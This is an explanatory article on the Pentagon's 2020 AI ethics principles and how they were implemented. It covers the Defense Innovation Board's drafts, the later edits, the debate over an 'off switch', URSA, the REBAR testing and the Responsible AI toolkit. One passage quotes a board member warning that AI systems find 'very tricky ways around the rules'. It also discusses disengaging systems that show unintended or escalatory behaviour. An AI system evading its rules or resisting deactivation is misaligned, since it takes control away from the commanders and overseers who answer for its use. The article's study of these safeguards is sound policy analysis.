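# War on the Rocks on the Defense Innovation Board's AI ethics principles

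## What the board recommended and what the Pentagon adopted, 2018 to 2020

In February 2020 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) adopted five ethical principles for its use of artificial intelligence. Its AI was to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, whether it sorted personnel files or guided a weapon. The Pentagon took these five words from the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers, and rewrote some of the definitions. In the years around the adoption, contributors to War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, asked whether such general principles could change how the military designs, uses and buys AI.

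War on the Rocks publishes analysis and debate on strategy, defence and foreign affairs. Ryan Evans, a former think-tank researcher and Pentagon civil servant, founded it in 2013. He said in BloombergQuint's *Read This If You Want to Sound Smart on National Security* that he wanted to bring "more experienced voices" into the conversation. Its contributors include former officers, diplomats, intelligence professionals and scholars of war. The editors impose no conclusions on them, so each article gives its writer's own view. Senior officers read the magazine, and the Pentagon's advisers cited two of its articles in their work on the principles.

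Those advisers were the Defense Innovation Board (the board), an independent committee that advises the Pentagon's leaders. Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, chaired it at the time. Its members included the roboticist Daniela Rus, the computer designer Danny Hillis and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. According to CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*, the Pentagon could accept, modify or reject the board's proposals.

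### Why the Pentagon asked for principles

The request followed a protest at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses algorithms to interpret aerial footage from conflict zones and pick out possible targets. Google worked on the programme, at first without telling the public. In 2018 about 4,000 of its employees signed a petition against the work. Google then said it would not renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

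Michael Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, traced the principles directly to the protest. By his account, the military needed Silicon Valley's engineers and feared more refusals, so Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked the board for ethical principles that would show good faith. Klare also saw the principles as a response to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. Klare himself took part in the board's consultations, and he wrote for the Arms Control Association, which submitted a statement to the board.

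Officials gave a different account. The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy had promised guiding principles, and Congress had made a senior official responsible for ethical policies on AI. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan had run Project Maven before he became director of the Joint AI Center, which led the Pentagon's AI work from 2018. He insisted in Breaking Defense's *DoD Adopts AI Ethics Principles* that the Pentagon would have written principles "regardless of the angst in the tech industry". Yet he came close to conceding Klare's point when he said that Maven might have gone better if the Pentagon had had the principles, and been open about its aims, when the project began.

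### Fifteen months of consultation

The U.S. Department of Defense (2019) dates the assignment to July 2018, and the board voted on 31 October 2019. In between, it held three expert roundtables, at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. It planned a public hearing alongside each one but cancelled the Harvard hearing because a federal shutdown had closed the office that must give notice of such meetings.

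According to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, more than 100 experts gave their views and the public sent in almost 200 pages of comments. Participants in the roundtables, who did not necessarily endorse the resulting principles, included Yann LeCun of Facebook, Dario Amodei (then at OpenAI), a retired four-star general, an adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross and an activist from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Michael McQuade, who led the project on the board, told CSET's reporter that those consulted included "people who believe there is no ethical use of AI".

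A separate process ran inside the government. A working group from about 25 defence organisations, with officials from partner countries, met 13 times. The board held a classified "red team" session, in which participants attack a proposal to find its weak points, and a table-top exercise, in which they talk through an imagined crisis. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians scrutinised the draft, and the board credited them with showing where the principles might cause operational problems. Outsiders cannot tell what those sessions changed.

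Some contributors doubted that AI called for much that was new. Eliahu Niewood (2019), in *MITRE Statement to the Defense Innovation Board's Project on AI Principles*, argued that AI does not fundamentally change how the military uses advanced weapons. Many air-to-air missiles already find their own aimpoint after launch. The board partly agreed, and in the supporting document to its *AI Principles*, which is much longer than the report itself, it called AI different "in degree, rather than kind" in some respects. It then listed its concerns: software that replaces human judgment, systems that existing tests cannot certify, and mistakes no person would make, such as an image classifier confusing a turtle with a rifle.

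### What the law and Directive 3000.09 already covered

The board worked from the premise that AI principles add to existing law and policy without replacing any of it.

The most important existing body of rules is the law of war, the international law that governs conduct in armed conflict. The Pentagon's manual rests it on five ideas:

- military necessity permits the lawful measures needed to defeat an enemy quickly
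- humanity forbids suffering that serves no military purpose
- proportionality forbids excessive harm
- distinction requires forces to tell combatants from civilians
- honor requires a measure of fairness between opponents

These duties fall on people, not the weapon. A missile that uses AI goes through the same legal review as one that doesn't, and a commander who launches it must still judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

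Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, dates from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't specify a level. American diplomats defended the word "appropriate" in 2016, arguing that no single standard fits every weapon because the right amount of judgment depends on factors such as what the weapon does, how its operator controls it and how near civilians are. The board called the directive's requirement "a standard to continue using" and used the word "appropriate" in its own first principle.

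The law of war and the directive both leave much of military AI uncovered. The law of war has little bearing on software that recommends promotions, and the directive governs autonomy, which the board distinguished from AI with two examples. Pave Tiger, a drone the Air Force cancelled in 1984, would count as an autonomous weapon though it had no AI. The Navy's Sea Hunter, an unmanned ship that hunts submarines, can carry AI but no weapons, so it is not subject to the senior review the directive requires. The principles were meant to cover all military AI, including non-combat uses.

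### The two texts compared

Defense Secretary Mark Esper accepted the principles in modified form. The U.S. Department of Defense published the official release, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, on 24 February 2020. *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*, a later department memorandum, gives the adoption date as 21 February.

| Principle | The board, October 2019 | The Pentagon, February 2020 |
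|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and answer for development, deployment, use "and outcomes" | "DoD personnel" exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and answer for development, deployment and use |
| Equitable | Deliberate steps to "avoid unintended bias" that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons" | Deliberate steps to "minimize unintended bias" |
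| Traceable | An engineering discipline advanced enough that "technical experts" understand the systems, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation | Development and deployment such that "relevant personnel" understand the systems, with the same auditable records |
| Reliable | A "well-defined domain of use"; safety, security and "robustness" that testers assure within it, over the whole life cycle | "Well-defined uses"; safety, security and "effectiveness" subject to testing and assurance within them, over the whole life cycle |
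| Governable | Ability to avoid "unintended harm or disruption"; "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" on "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | Ability to avoid "unintended consequences"; ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems on "unintended behavior" |

The Pentagon made the principles firmer by changing the board's "should" to "will" throughout. Most of its other edits loosened the text. Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* quotes Shanahan as saying that lawyers made most of the changes to suit the department, and that the result kept "the spirit and intent" of the original.

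The board had described **responsibility** in three layers. The first falls on the people who design, buy and test a system, and the second on commanders and operators during hostilities. The third applies afterwards, through military justice and the liability of the state. The Pentagon's deletion of "outcomes" does not affect the third layer, because rewording a principle cannot change the law of war. It does remove a wider commitment that someone answers for the result even when nobody broke a rule. Replacing "human beings" with "DoD personnel" makes it clearer who must act, but leaves out the contractors who build many of the systems. The board had also worried about contractors, because the government shields some suppliers from liability to third parties, which may tempt them to take more risks.

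The board chose the word **"equitable"** over the more usual "fair" because the Pentagon does not want fair fights. The board wanted some deliberate bias, for instance in a system that favours enemy combatants over civilians as targets. It was concerned about unintended bias, above all in personnel decisions, and cited a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped because it favoured men. The Pentagon replaced the board's "avoid" with "minimize", which is weaker but arguably more realistic, since the board itself held that every system has some bias built in. However, the Pentagon set no threshold for "minimize". It also cut the phrase about harm to persons, which widened the principle to all unintended bias but removed the only indication of which biases matter most.

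On traceability, the Pentagon asked for more than the board had. Shanahan pointed out that "relevant personnel", the Pentagon's term, is a broader group than the board's "technical experts", and it can include the commander who relies on a system as well as the engineer who built it. The Pentagon also applied the duty to how it develops and deploys its own systems, rather than to the state of a profession. The board had suggested datasheets that record where training data came from and what it is for, logs of who used a system and why, and reviews after each deployment.

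In the "reliable" principle, the Pentagon replaced the board's "robustness" with "effectiveness" and its "domain of use" with "uses". Robustness usually means that a system keeps working when conditions differ from those in the test or when an enemy tampers with its inputs, while effectiveness means that it does its job. A system can be effective on the test range and fragile outside it. The board had discussed that danger for several pages and warned that existing test methods are "insufficient" for software that keeps learning. "Uses" is also narrower than "domain of use", which suggests surroundings as well as purpose. The requirement to test for security covers part of what the new wording leaves out.

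### The off switch

The last principle went through three versions. GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles* quotes the draft that the board brought to its October meeting at Georgetown University. The draft called for an ability to "disengage or deactivate" any fielded system that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior", but did not specify whether a person or a machine would do it. Some members thought this left too much to chance. Drawing on his experience of building AI, Hillis said in Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check* that such systems find "very tricky ways around the rules". He wanted a reliable off switch that a human operator or an automatic trigger could throw.

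The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that the deliberations "swirled around the 'off switch question'" and that technical difficulties made them harder. Hillis and four other members took part by telephone. The board then added the words "human or automated" and passed the principles unanimously.

The board's final wording was a compromise. A footnote in the supporting document explains that the military already has weapons without AI that nobody can recall after a certain point, and that a stricter rule for AI "could constrain the Department". Speed was also a problem. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* observed that a system slow enough for a person to interrupt would often defeat its own purpose. So even the board's wording did not guarantee that a person could shut a system off, since an automatic cut-off would have satisfied it.

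The Pentagon removed "human or automated" and "escalatory or other", which brought the sentence back close to the draft that members had found too weak. The adopted text still requires some way to disengage a system that misbehaves, but it doesn't specify who or what disengages it. Klare (2020), in *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles*, took it to mean that human operators must have the ability, which is a natural reading but not the only possible one.

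The loss of "escalatory" is harder to weigh. "Unintended behavior" is broad enough to include unintended escalation, but an engineer who works only from the Pentagon's sentence has no prompt to think about escalation or safeguards against it. The board named escalation because it feared a "flash war", in which opposing systems react to each other faster than leaders can find a way out. It proposed equivalents of the circuit breakers that halt trading on a falling stock exchange: limits on the force a system may use, separation of AI cyber systems from one another, or several layers of authorisation. It also noted the sceptical reception of a 2019 War on the Rocks article that proposed an AI-based system of nuclear command.

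### The twelve recommendations

The board attached twelve recommendations to the principles. Several were administrative: the Pentagon should issue the principles through formal channels, set up a senior steering committee on AI, have the Joint AI Center check that offices apply the principles, and hold an annual conference on AI safety. Others aimed to build knowledge and skill through support for AI engineering as a discipline, training from junior ranks to senior leaders, a university research programme on safety, and studies of how AI affects deterrence and escalation. Three more concerned measurement, calling for research to make AI results reproducible, benchmarks for reliability that include comparison with human performance, and better testing methods.

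In its ninth recommendation, which had the most bearing on daily decisions, the board proposed that the Joint AI Center rank the Pentagon's uses of AI by their ethical, safety and legal risk. How much scrutiny a project received would depend on the maturity of the technology and the damage a failure could do. Offices could quickly adopt mature tools for low-risk jobs, but would be more cautious with tools that were immature or could do serious harm if they failed. The board applied the same reasoning to explanations and assurance. A system may need little or none of either when no life, well-being or property is at stake, but a great deal when lives depend on it.

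Without such a ranking, the principles are worded the same for a maintenance forecast as for a targeting aid, and an official has to guess how much testing or human judgment is enough. The board admitted that some principles may override others depending on context, which makes the lack of a ranking more awkward. Brookings counted the ranking among the board's "most thoughtful and most consequential recommendations". The Pentagon adopted the five principles in its release of 24 February, which did not mention the ranking.

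### Broad wording and the charge of "ethics-washing"

Reporters at the announcement pressed Shanahan on how vague the principles were. He replied that the breadth was deliberate. "Tech adapts, tech evolves," he said, and the last thing the Pentagon wanted was to "put handcuffs on the department". He wanted the details in guidance that officials could revise as the technology changed, but he did not claim that this guidance already existed. He called the board's 15 months of study "the easy part" and said the hard part was working out where the principles apply, from data and algorithms through field tests to a commander's accountability for lethal errors. That work might require a new version of Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023.

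He also predicted in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) that the nation that successfully puts AI principles into practice "will lead in AI for many years".

The best-known objection appeared the same day in an Associated Press report, which Fortune ran as *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) and PBS also published online. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare and had taken part in one of the board's roundtables, told the agency, "I worry that the principles are a bit of an ethics-washing project." Ethics-washing means using ethical language to improve an institution's reputation without changing its conduct. "The word 'appropriate' is open to a lot of interpretations," she added.

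Her second remark is easier to test. Most of the first principle's meaning, and much of the third's, depends on the word "appropriate," which neither text defines. The diplomats' 2016 argument explains why one definition could not fit every system, but not why the Pentagon could not set a level for each kind of system, which is roughly what the ranking by risk would have allowed. Nobody could have settled the charge of ethics-washing in February 2020, because it depends on what the Pentagon did next.

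The early signs were mixed. Shanahan had hired an ethicist to lead the work, and the Pentagon's steering committee on AI already had an ethics group. But the first contract terms were to be "non-obligatory", encouraging suppliers without binding them. Esper's statement at the adoption put the need to "accelerate the adoption of AI" first, and Klare pointed out that the Pentagon was asking Congress for $800 million for the Joint AI Center and Project Maven while the work on ethics had barely begun. Daniels and Williams were already arguing in War on the Rocks that year about how to turn principles into design requirements. The Pentagon did not release its own plan for carrying out the principles, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, until June 2022.

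## Turning principles into design requirements and training, 2020 to 2021

About four weeks before the Pentagon adopted the principles, War on the Rocks published a proposal for applying them, *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* (Daniels and Williams, 2020). Daniels and Williams called general principles like the board's a useful frame, but thought engineers would struggle to put "reliability" or "equitability" into practice, especially on a nearly finished system. They wanted legal and ethical analysis to begin before a programme's first formal approval and continue until the system is in the field.

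Both men worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that advises the Pentagon. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for the Pentagon's riskier research, funded their work. They were part of a team of lawyers, philosophers, analysts and military experts who advised a DARPA programme. They were therefore recommending a method they practised for a living, which gave them direct experience of it and a stake in its reputation.

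### Why start so early

Daniels and Williams began with a chicken-and-egg problem. Experts know roughly what could go wrong with military AI, but they have few concrete problems to solve until a design exists. By the time the system is finished, the developers have chosen the sensors, the training data and the operator's screen, and a reviewer who finds a fault can only accept it, restrict the system's use or ask for an expensive redesign. For example, a team that decides in its first month to rely on neural networks to recognise human behaviour in images has already settled much of how reliable the system can be. Daniels and Williams thought reliability research on this task was lacking.

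They therefore wanted the analysis to start "long before" Milestone A, when officials approve a programme to begin maturing its technology. It would then follow a spiral, in which developers build a prototype, test it, review its technical and ethical limits, and repeat the process. Reviewers would compare the system's ideal performance with its actual performance and with how well a person does the same job.

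Most of Daniels and Williams's tools adapt paperwork that defence engineers already know. A list of requirements normally covers things like computer vision and navigation, and they would add duties from the law of war and from court rulings on liability for harm. They would also have developers describe the system in plain language, using questions DARPA already asks its own officials: what is the system trying to do, what are the limits of current practice, and what are the risks? They called this "explainability", though the word more often means working out why a neural network produced a particular output.

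The answers would go into a separate paper trail for legal, moral and ethical concerns, modelled on the documents developers already use to track technical risks. It would record what the system depends on, where it might fail and which questions still need research. Developers would also have to use one set of terms, because subcontractors often use different names for the same component, which confuses anyone assessing the whole system.

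To find the risks, the team would walk through a mission from start to finish and mark each point where the machine makes a decision or hands control to a person. Checks for bias would cover the training data, the weight the software gives to each factor, and the ways operator and machine can mislead each other. Daniels and Williams acknowledged that developers often had to rely on soldiers' recollections of combat, because in most cases nobody had collected data on the places and conditions in which a system would operate.

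### A robot unsure who is a civilian

The programme they advised was Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA). According to DARPA's *URSA*, the programme aimed to build systems that would detect hostile forces in a city before American troops met them, with people making the final decision on how to respond. URSA, which was not a weapon, would send robots and drones ahead of a patrol to watch people and perhaps warn them to leave.

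Daniels and Williams used one legal duty to show how ethical principles become design requirements. They wrote that the law of war requires forces to treat a person of unknown status as a civilian. A machine that cannot determine a person's status must therefore check with a human operator before it does anything that might cause that person disproportionate harm, and its designers have to allow time for this check.

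They gave no figures, but some invented ones can illustrate the timing. Suppose a robot is 60 metres ahead of a patrol that walks at 1.5 metres a second, so the patrol will reach the robot's position in 40 seconds. The radio link adds 5 seconds in total, and one operator reviews the alerts one at a time, taking 15 seconds for each. If several alerts about people standing near the robot arrive together, the timing is as follows.

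| Alerts in the queue | Time until the last answer | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 15 = 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 2 | 5 + 30 = 35 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 5 + 45 = 50 seconds | None (10 seconds late) |

With three alerts, the patrol meets the third person before anyone has decided whether that person is a threat. There is time to review two alerts only because the people are standing still. If one of them walks towards the patrol at the patrol's speed, the gap closes in 20 seconds, which is how long one review takes.

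The designers could fix the three-alert case in several ways. They could keep the robot at least 75 metres ahead, add a second reviewer, or have the patrol slow to 1.2 metres a second. They could also cut each review to under 12 seconds, but that saves time at the expense of the human judgment the check exists to protect. Whichever they choose, several requirements follow:

- the robot treats a person as a civilian until an operator answers, and never takes silence as permission
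- the radio link has a maximum delay, which testers measure in streets as well as on open ground
- the patrol receives a signal to stop when the queue grows too long to clear in time
- the operator sees how long remains for each alert
- the system records what it detected, what the operator saw and what the operator decided

The calculations also support starting early. The robot's distance from the patrol depends on its radio and sensors, and the number of reviewers affects the size of the unit that uses it. An ethics review just before deployment could find the problem of the third alert, but by then most remedies would require new hardware or more people.

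Soldiers already work within limits like these. In FCW's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019), Lt. Col. Philip Root, who managed URSA, described a van approaching a checkpoint at 55 miles an hour. Soldiers have 15 seconds to decide whether it is full of explosives or children. With the invented delays above, a remote reviewer would answer 5 seconds too late. Soldiers at a checkpoint put up stop signs and may fire flares to learn more from the driver's reactions. URSA was meant to do something similar with drones. Root acknowledged that a person who ignores a drone might be deaf, and one who throws a rock at it might just be angry.

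Those doubts affect the wording of an alert. Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons who advised URSA, told Defense One in *Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019) that he was comfortable with machines that present facts but less so with machines that make judgments. An operator can weigh a fact such as "did not respond to two warnings," but an operator with 15 seconds is likely to accept a conclusion such as "probably hostile."

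### Results from URSA

Daniels and Williams described a method but reported no measured results. They did not identify any part of URSA that changed because of the ethics work, or compare URSA with a programme that had left ethics until the end. They also did not estimate the cost, though they conceded that the extra staff and documents might seem onerous.

Other accounts confirm that URSA followed the method. Root consulted the ethicists before he had any contractors, and FCW reported that the panel met every quarter and gave written technical guidance. Root told Defense One in March 2019 that the early analysis had "proven to be absolutely essential", but this was before field trials that he thought might show that "this is different than we thought".

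There is little later evidence about URSA. Kitware, a software company that worked on URSA, reported that its team was the only one to reach the second phase, with field tests planned until spring 2022 and continued work on ethics. Col. Jonathan Bennett, who watched a demonstration with other military police leaders in April 2023, wrote that they were "highly impressed", but he gave no figures for how often the system mistook civilians for threats. URSA therefore shows that a research programme can involve ethicists from the start, but not that the result was a safer system.

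### Speed, paperwork and competing goals

Morgan Dwyer saw different obstacles in *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation*, a 2019 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. While Daniels and Williams worried mainly that ethics would come too late in development, Dwyer worried that the Pentagon was dismantling the slow, careful process the principles seemed to need. Congress had handed most purchasing decisions to the individual services and created faster routes that skip traditional oversight.

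The board had encouraged the change in an earlier study of software, where it urged the Pentagon to maximise speed and replace strict requirements with lists of desired features. Dwyer asked whether the AI principles would then be requirements or just features. A developer can postpone a feature when time runs short, but should not be able to postpone a check on people who might be civilians.

This weakens part of the case for "day zero" ethics. A programme on a fast route may have no Milestone A for the ethics work to precede, and the ethics paper trail is the kind of documentation that Dwyer feared could burden fast-moving software teams. The repeated reviews suit these programmes better, because modern software teams already build and test in short cycles. For example, a team could automatically rerun the three-alert case after every update.

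Dwyer also asked who decides when goals conflict, a question Daniels and Williams largely passed over. Engineers routinely give up some of one objective to gain more of another. In the robot example, a second reviewer costs money and a slower patrol may be more exposed to attack. An ethics team can point out these trade-offs, but someone with authority has to decide on them. Dwyer wanted the Pentagon to establish which trade-offs it would accept and who could approve them, and suggested using its current AI projects to work this out.

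### Trying to measure ethical performance

Root had noticed in 2019 that URSA's contractors "just want a number" for harm. DARPA later set out to provide such numbers through a programme called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV). DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts to develop ways to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how well an autonomous weapon would behave in it. ASIMOV does not build weapons. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, admitted, "We don’t know if what we’re trying to do is even possible."

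Kitware won one of the contracts, worth $3.9 million, and said it would build on the Pentagon's five principles (Kitware, 2024). In May 2026, researchers from Kitware and several of its partners published *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a DARPA-funded test that breaks the five principles down into 43 attributes, such as recognising bystanders, and then into 135 things that a computer can check in a simulation. *REBAR* uses the Pentagon's wording but cites the board's document as the source.

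Diller and colleagues tried the test on a simulated drone that searches for military targets, such as a mobile radar, and reports them. The simulations varied how well hidden the targets were, how many civilians were present and how close they stood. The drone was good at recognising both civilians and enemy forces, and it usually completed its mission. But it was bad at holding back from marking targets near bystanders, even in the easier scenarios. They concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

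The drone could recognise the civilians, so poor recognition does not explain the failure. The conditions that Diller and colleagues list for engaging a target concern the software's confidence in what it has detected, and none mentions bystanders. If that list is complete, the drone failed to meet a requirement that nobody had given it. Daniels and Williams had warned about gaps of this kind, and an early mission walkthrough would probably have found this one. However, the drone's software was a simple program built to demonstrate the test, and Diller and colleagues did not compare doing ethics work early with doing it late.

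The headline score alone can mislead a buyer, because it can rise when a drone fails an easy check. Each check has a difficulty from 0 to 100. A drone that passes several checks gets the difficulty of the easiest one it passed, along with a "confidence" figure for the share it passed. In one worked example, a drone passes checks rated 30, 50 and 80, so it scores 30 with 100% confidence. On the next run it fails the check rated 30, so its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to about 67%.

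The term "ethical difficulty" is also ambiguous. In Diller and colleagues' vehicle-recognition example, it depends on rain, fog, altitude and the time of day. These affect how hard a vehicle is to see, which is different from how hard a decision is morally. Users can adjust the difficulty ratings to suit their purposes, which makes the test flexible but also lets a supplier make a scenario look harder than it is.

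Diller and colleagues also acknowledged that breaking principles down into checks takes a lot of work by people who understand both robotics and the mission. They noted that a simulation cannot show whether a physical off switch works or whether the hardware would survive an enemy's tampering.

Combining several measures into one judgment is harder still. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, assumed that adequate measures of ethical performance already existed and asked how much each should count. They work at the University of New South Wales, another ASIMOV contractor, though they may have written the paper separately from the programme. Their method weights each measure by how much it varies across simulations. By their own account, if casualties are high in every scenario, they should count for less, because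 they do little to separate one option from another. This is a reasonable way to rank options, but it would be a poor guide to whether a commander should choose any of them. They leave the final choice to a human commander, who would need to know what the weights omit.

### Teaching people when to trust a machine

Better design helps little if users misunderstand the system. Joe Chapa addressed this problem in *Trust and Tech*, which War on the Rocks published in March 2021. Chapa was an Air Force officer who had flown Predator drones and held a doctorate in philosophy. He later became the Department of the Air Force's chief responsible AI ethics officer, according to Orbit Works' *Joseph O Chapa*.

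Chapa compared working with AI to learning to fly on instruments. A pilot in thick cloud cannot see the horizon, and after a long, steady turn may feel level while the aircraft is still banking. Pilots train until they can trust the instruments over their own senses. They also learn to compare one instrument with another, because any of them can fail. People who use AI need the same mix of trust and suspicion, and they are unlikely to learn this from a user manual.

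The comparison is imperfect because an altimeter measures one thing and fails in a few well-known ways, so instructors can teach pilots what to look for. An image classifier can be right thousands of times and then fail without warning on a picture that looks ordinary to a person. Its users need some idea of how it was trained, as well as practice with it.

Chapa's example of image labelling shows why. It comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which studied software that labels what people in photographs are doing and who is doing it. The researchers selected roughly 60,000 images of human activities from a collection of about 125,000. In the training images, 33% of the cooks were men. When the software labelled new images, it identified only 16% of the cooks as men, exaggerating the imbalance in its training data.

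Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the software, and the figure rose to 20%, recovering only 4 of the 17 percentage points that the software had lost. The adjustment was meant only to restore the proportions in the training data, so even complete success would have left men at 33%. Across all activities, the adjustment reduced the exaggeration by about 40% and barely changed overall accuracy, so someone who checked only the accuracy score would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The software is now long out of date, and these figures don't measure the error rates of current systems, but an operator still needs to know that software can exaggerate a pattern in its training data.

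Chapa argued that the military should buy commercial AI courses to teach such things widely. Existing courses can reach people sooner than new ones, and the basics of training data and error are the same for companies and the military. Commercial courses are less likely to cover enemies who feed a system false data, or what an officer must check before relying on the system's advice in an attack, so the services would have to teach those parts themselves.

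Chapa did not discuss the five principles by name, but his argument bears on two of them. The "responsible" principle, as the U.S. Department of Defense adopted it, calls for judgment, and someone who cannot tell when a task is beyond a system's abilities has little basis for judging. The "traceable" principle calls for understanding, and training is one way to provide it. But training cannot replace the records that Daniels and Williams wanted from developers. An officer may know that biased data produces biased results and still be unable to judge a particular system if its developers never recorded what data they used.

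## The Responsible AI programme and the criticism that ethics lagged behind speed, 2020 to 2024

While Daniels, Williams and Chapa were making their proposals in War on the Rocks, the Joint AI Center was looking for ways to apply the principles across the Pentagon, an effort it called Responsible AI. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, noted that the centre used the same label with allies. By the spring of 2021 the centre had also tried out a training course, Responsible AI Champions. But the course could influence only the people who took it, and the centre did not control the services that make most purchasing decisions.

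### Orders to make a plan

In a U.S. Department of Defense memo dated 26 May 2021, Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, set deadlines for the rest of the Pentagon. She reaffirmed the principles for AI "of any scale" and divided the work into six areas, or tenets: governance, the trust of the troops who use AI, development and purchasing, the validation of requirements, cooperation with outsiders and allies, and the workforce.

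The military departments and 15 other offices, including those of the general counsel and the inspector general, had 14 days to name a colonel or a civilian of equal rank to a new working council. The Joint AI Center then had 30 days to train the appointees. The council had to deliver a report on purchasing within 120 days and a final plan within 150 days, by 23 October 2021. Hicks signed the plan, titled the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the Pathway), in June 2022, about eight months late.

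These orders were binding, but they only required officials to attend, train, report and plan. Hicks did not tell programme managers to test or document any particular system differently. She had the Joint AI Center coordinate the work but did not give it the power to stop a project that ignored the principles.

### Worksheets for suppliers

The Defense Innovation Unit, which awards prototype contracts to technology companies, wrote guidelines that dealt more closely with individual systems. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, reports that companies had been asking the unit how to match their proposals to the principles. The unit published the guidelines in response on 15 November 2021, according to Vergun's *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*. A spokesperson called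 them "highly prescriptive and rooted in action" in VentureBeat's *Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021).

The guidelines consist of worksheets for planning, development and deployment. Suppliers and officials use them to answer questions such as who a system might harm, how they will measure its performance and what they will do about errors. Jared Dunnmon, a technical director at the unit, told Federal News Network that the worksheets were for the unit's own programmes, though he hoped others would use them too. A contract could require a supplier to complete them, but no statute did, and other Pentagon offices were free to ignore them.

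Eleven suppliers tried the worksheets in 2022. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*, each worksheet took roughly 2 to 6 hours, or 6 to 18 hours for all three stages, and risky projects could take longer. The review acknowledges that some suppliers at first gave answers too short to judge. One hesitated to explain how it checked for bias because it feared revealing commercial secrets. The unit resolved this by promising confidentiality and asking for the measures the company used rather than its source code.

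Under the unit's modest standard for success, a project could complete the process without solving its problems, as long as the team had found and recorded them. This makes companies more willing to admit faults, but someone else must decide whether a recorded fault is serious enough to stop the project.

Oversight was weakest after deployment. The Pentagon often lacked the staff or tools to monitor a supplier's system and relied on the supplier to do it. Its offices rarely set aside money for monitoring, and the unit knew of no AI audit of a deployed defence system. Yet the "reliable" principle calls for testing and assurance over a system's entire life.

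The unit also found no systematic way to decide which projects needed the most scrutiny, and asked for a simple tool to screen them by risk. The Defense Innovation Board had recommended a ranking by risk in 2019, but three years later the people applying the principles still did not have one.

### The Pathway's 64 tasks

The Pathway was meant to spread such work to the whole Pentagon. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* describes the principles as "not quite sufficient" to guide everything from development to operations, and the Pathway as the next step. The 47-page plan divides Hicks's six tenets into 64 "lines of effort", each with one or more tasks for particular offices. The new Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which had absorbed the Joint AI Center that February, coordinated them.

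Each part of the Pentagon had a Responsible AI lead. FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022) reported that the leads were to share good examples, failures and ways to reduce risk. Diane Staheli, who ran Responsible AI at the CDAO, said in the office's *RAI, In Her Own Words* that her team's early work included collecting data for an inventory of the Pentagon's AI and working on the purchasing tasks with Tradewind, the office's marketplace for buying AI.

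The Pathway carried the deputy secretary's authority, so the offices assigned its tasks were responsible for completing them. But many of the tasks were organisational, such as inventories and training plans, and an office could complete them without changing any system. Developers needed something they could use on their own projects, which the CDAO released in November 2023.

### One project through the toolkit

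The Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit* is a website with a long series of questions and a list of software tools that help answer them. Each question has labels for the people it concerns, such as the programme manager, data engineers or testers. The questions follow six steps whose initials spell SHIELD.

The toolkit's example is a project to detect and track objects. In the table below, the software finds vehicles in drone footage, and its developers trained it mostly on desert video. The snow and the figures are invented.

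| Step | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Set foundations | Identifies the relevant laws and principles, and records a concern: in snow, the software may confidently mistake a civilian lorry for a military one |
| Hone operationalizations | Turns the concern into a measure: the software must flag at least 95% of snowy images as unfamiliar |
| Improve and innovate | Adds a tool that compares new images with the training data and sends unfamiliar ones to an analyst |
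| Evaluate progress | Tests 1,000 snowy images, of which the software flags 900 |
| Log for traceability | Records the data, the test, the result and the decision that follows |
| Detect via continuous monitoring | Watches for declining performance after deployment, for instance when the drone gets a new camera |

The software flagged 90% of the images, which is short of the target. For the other 100, it gave an answer without warning the analyst that its training data included few images like them. The team could make the tool more sensitive, but it would then flag more ordinary images too, giving analysts more to check.

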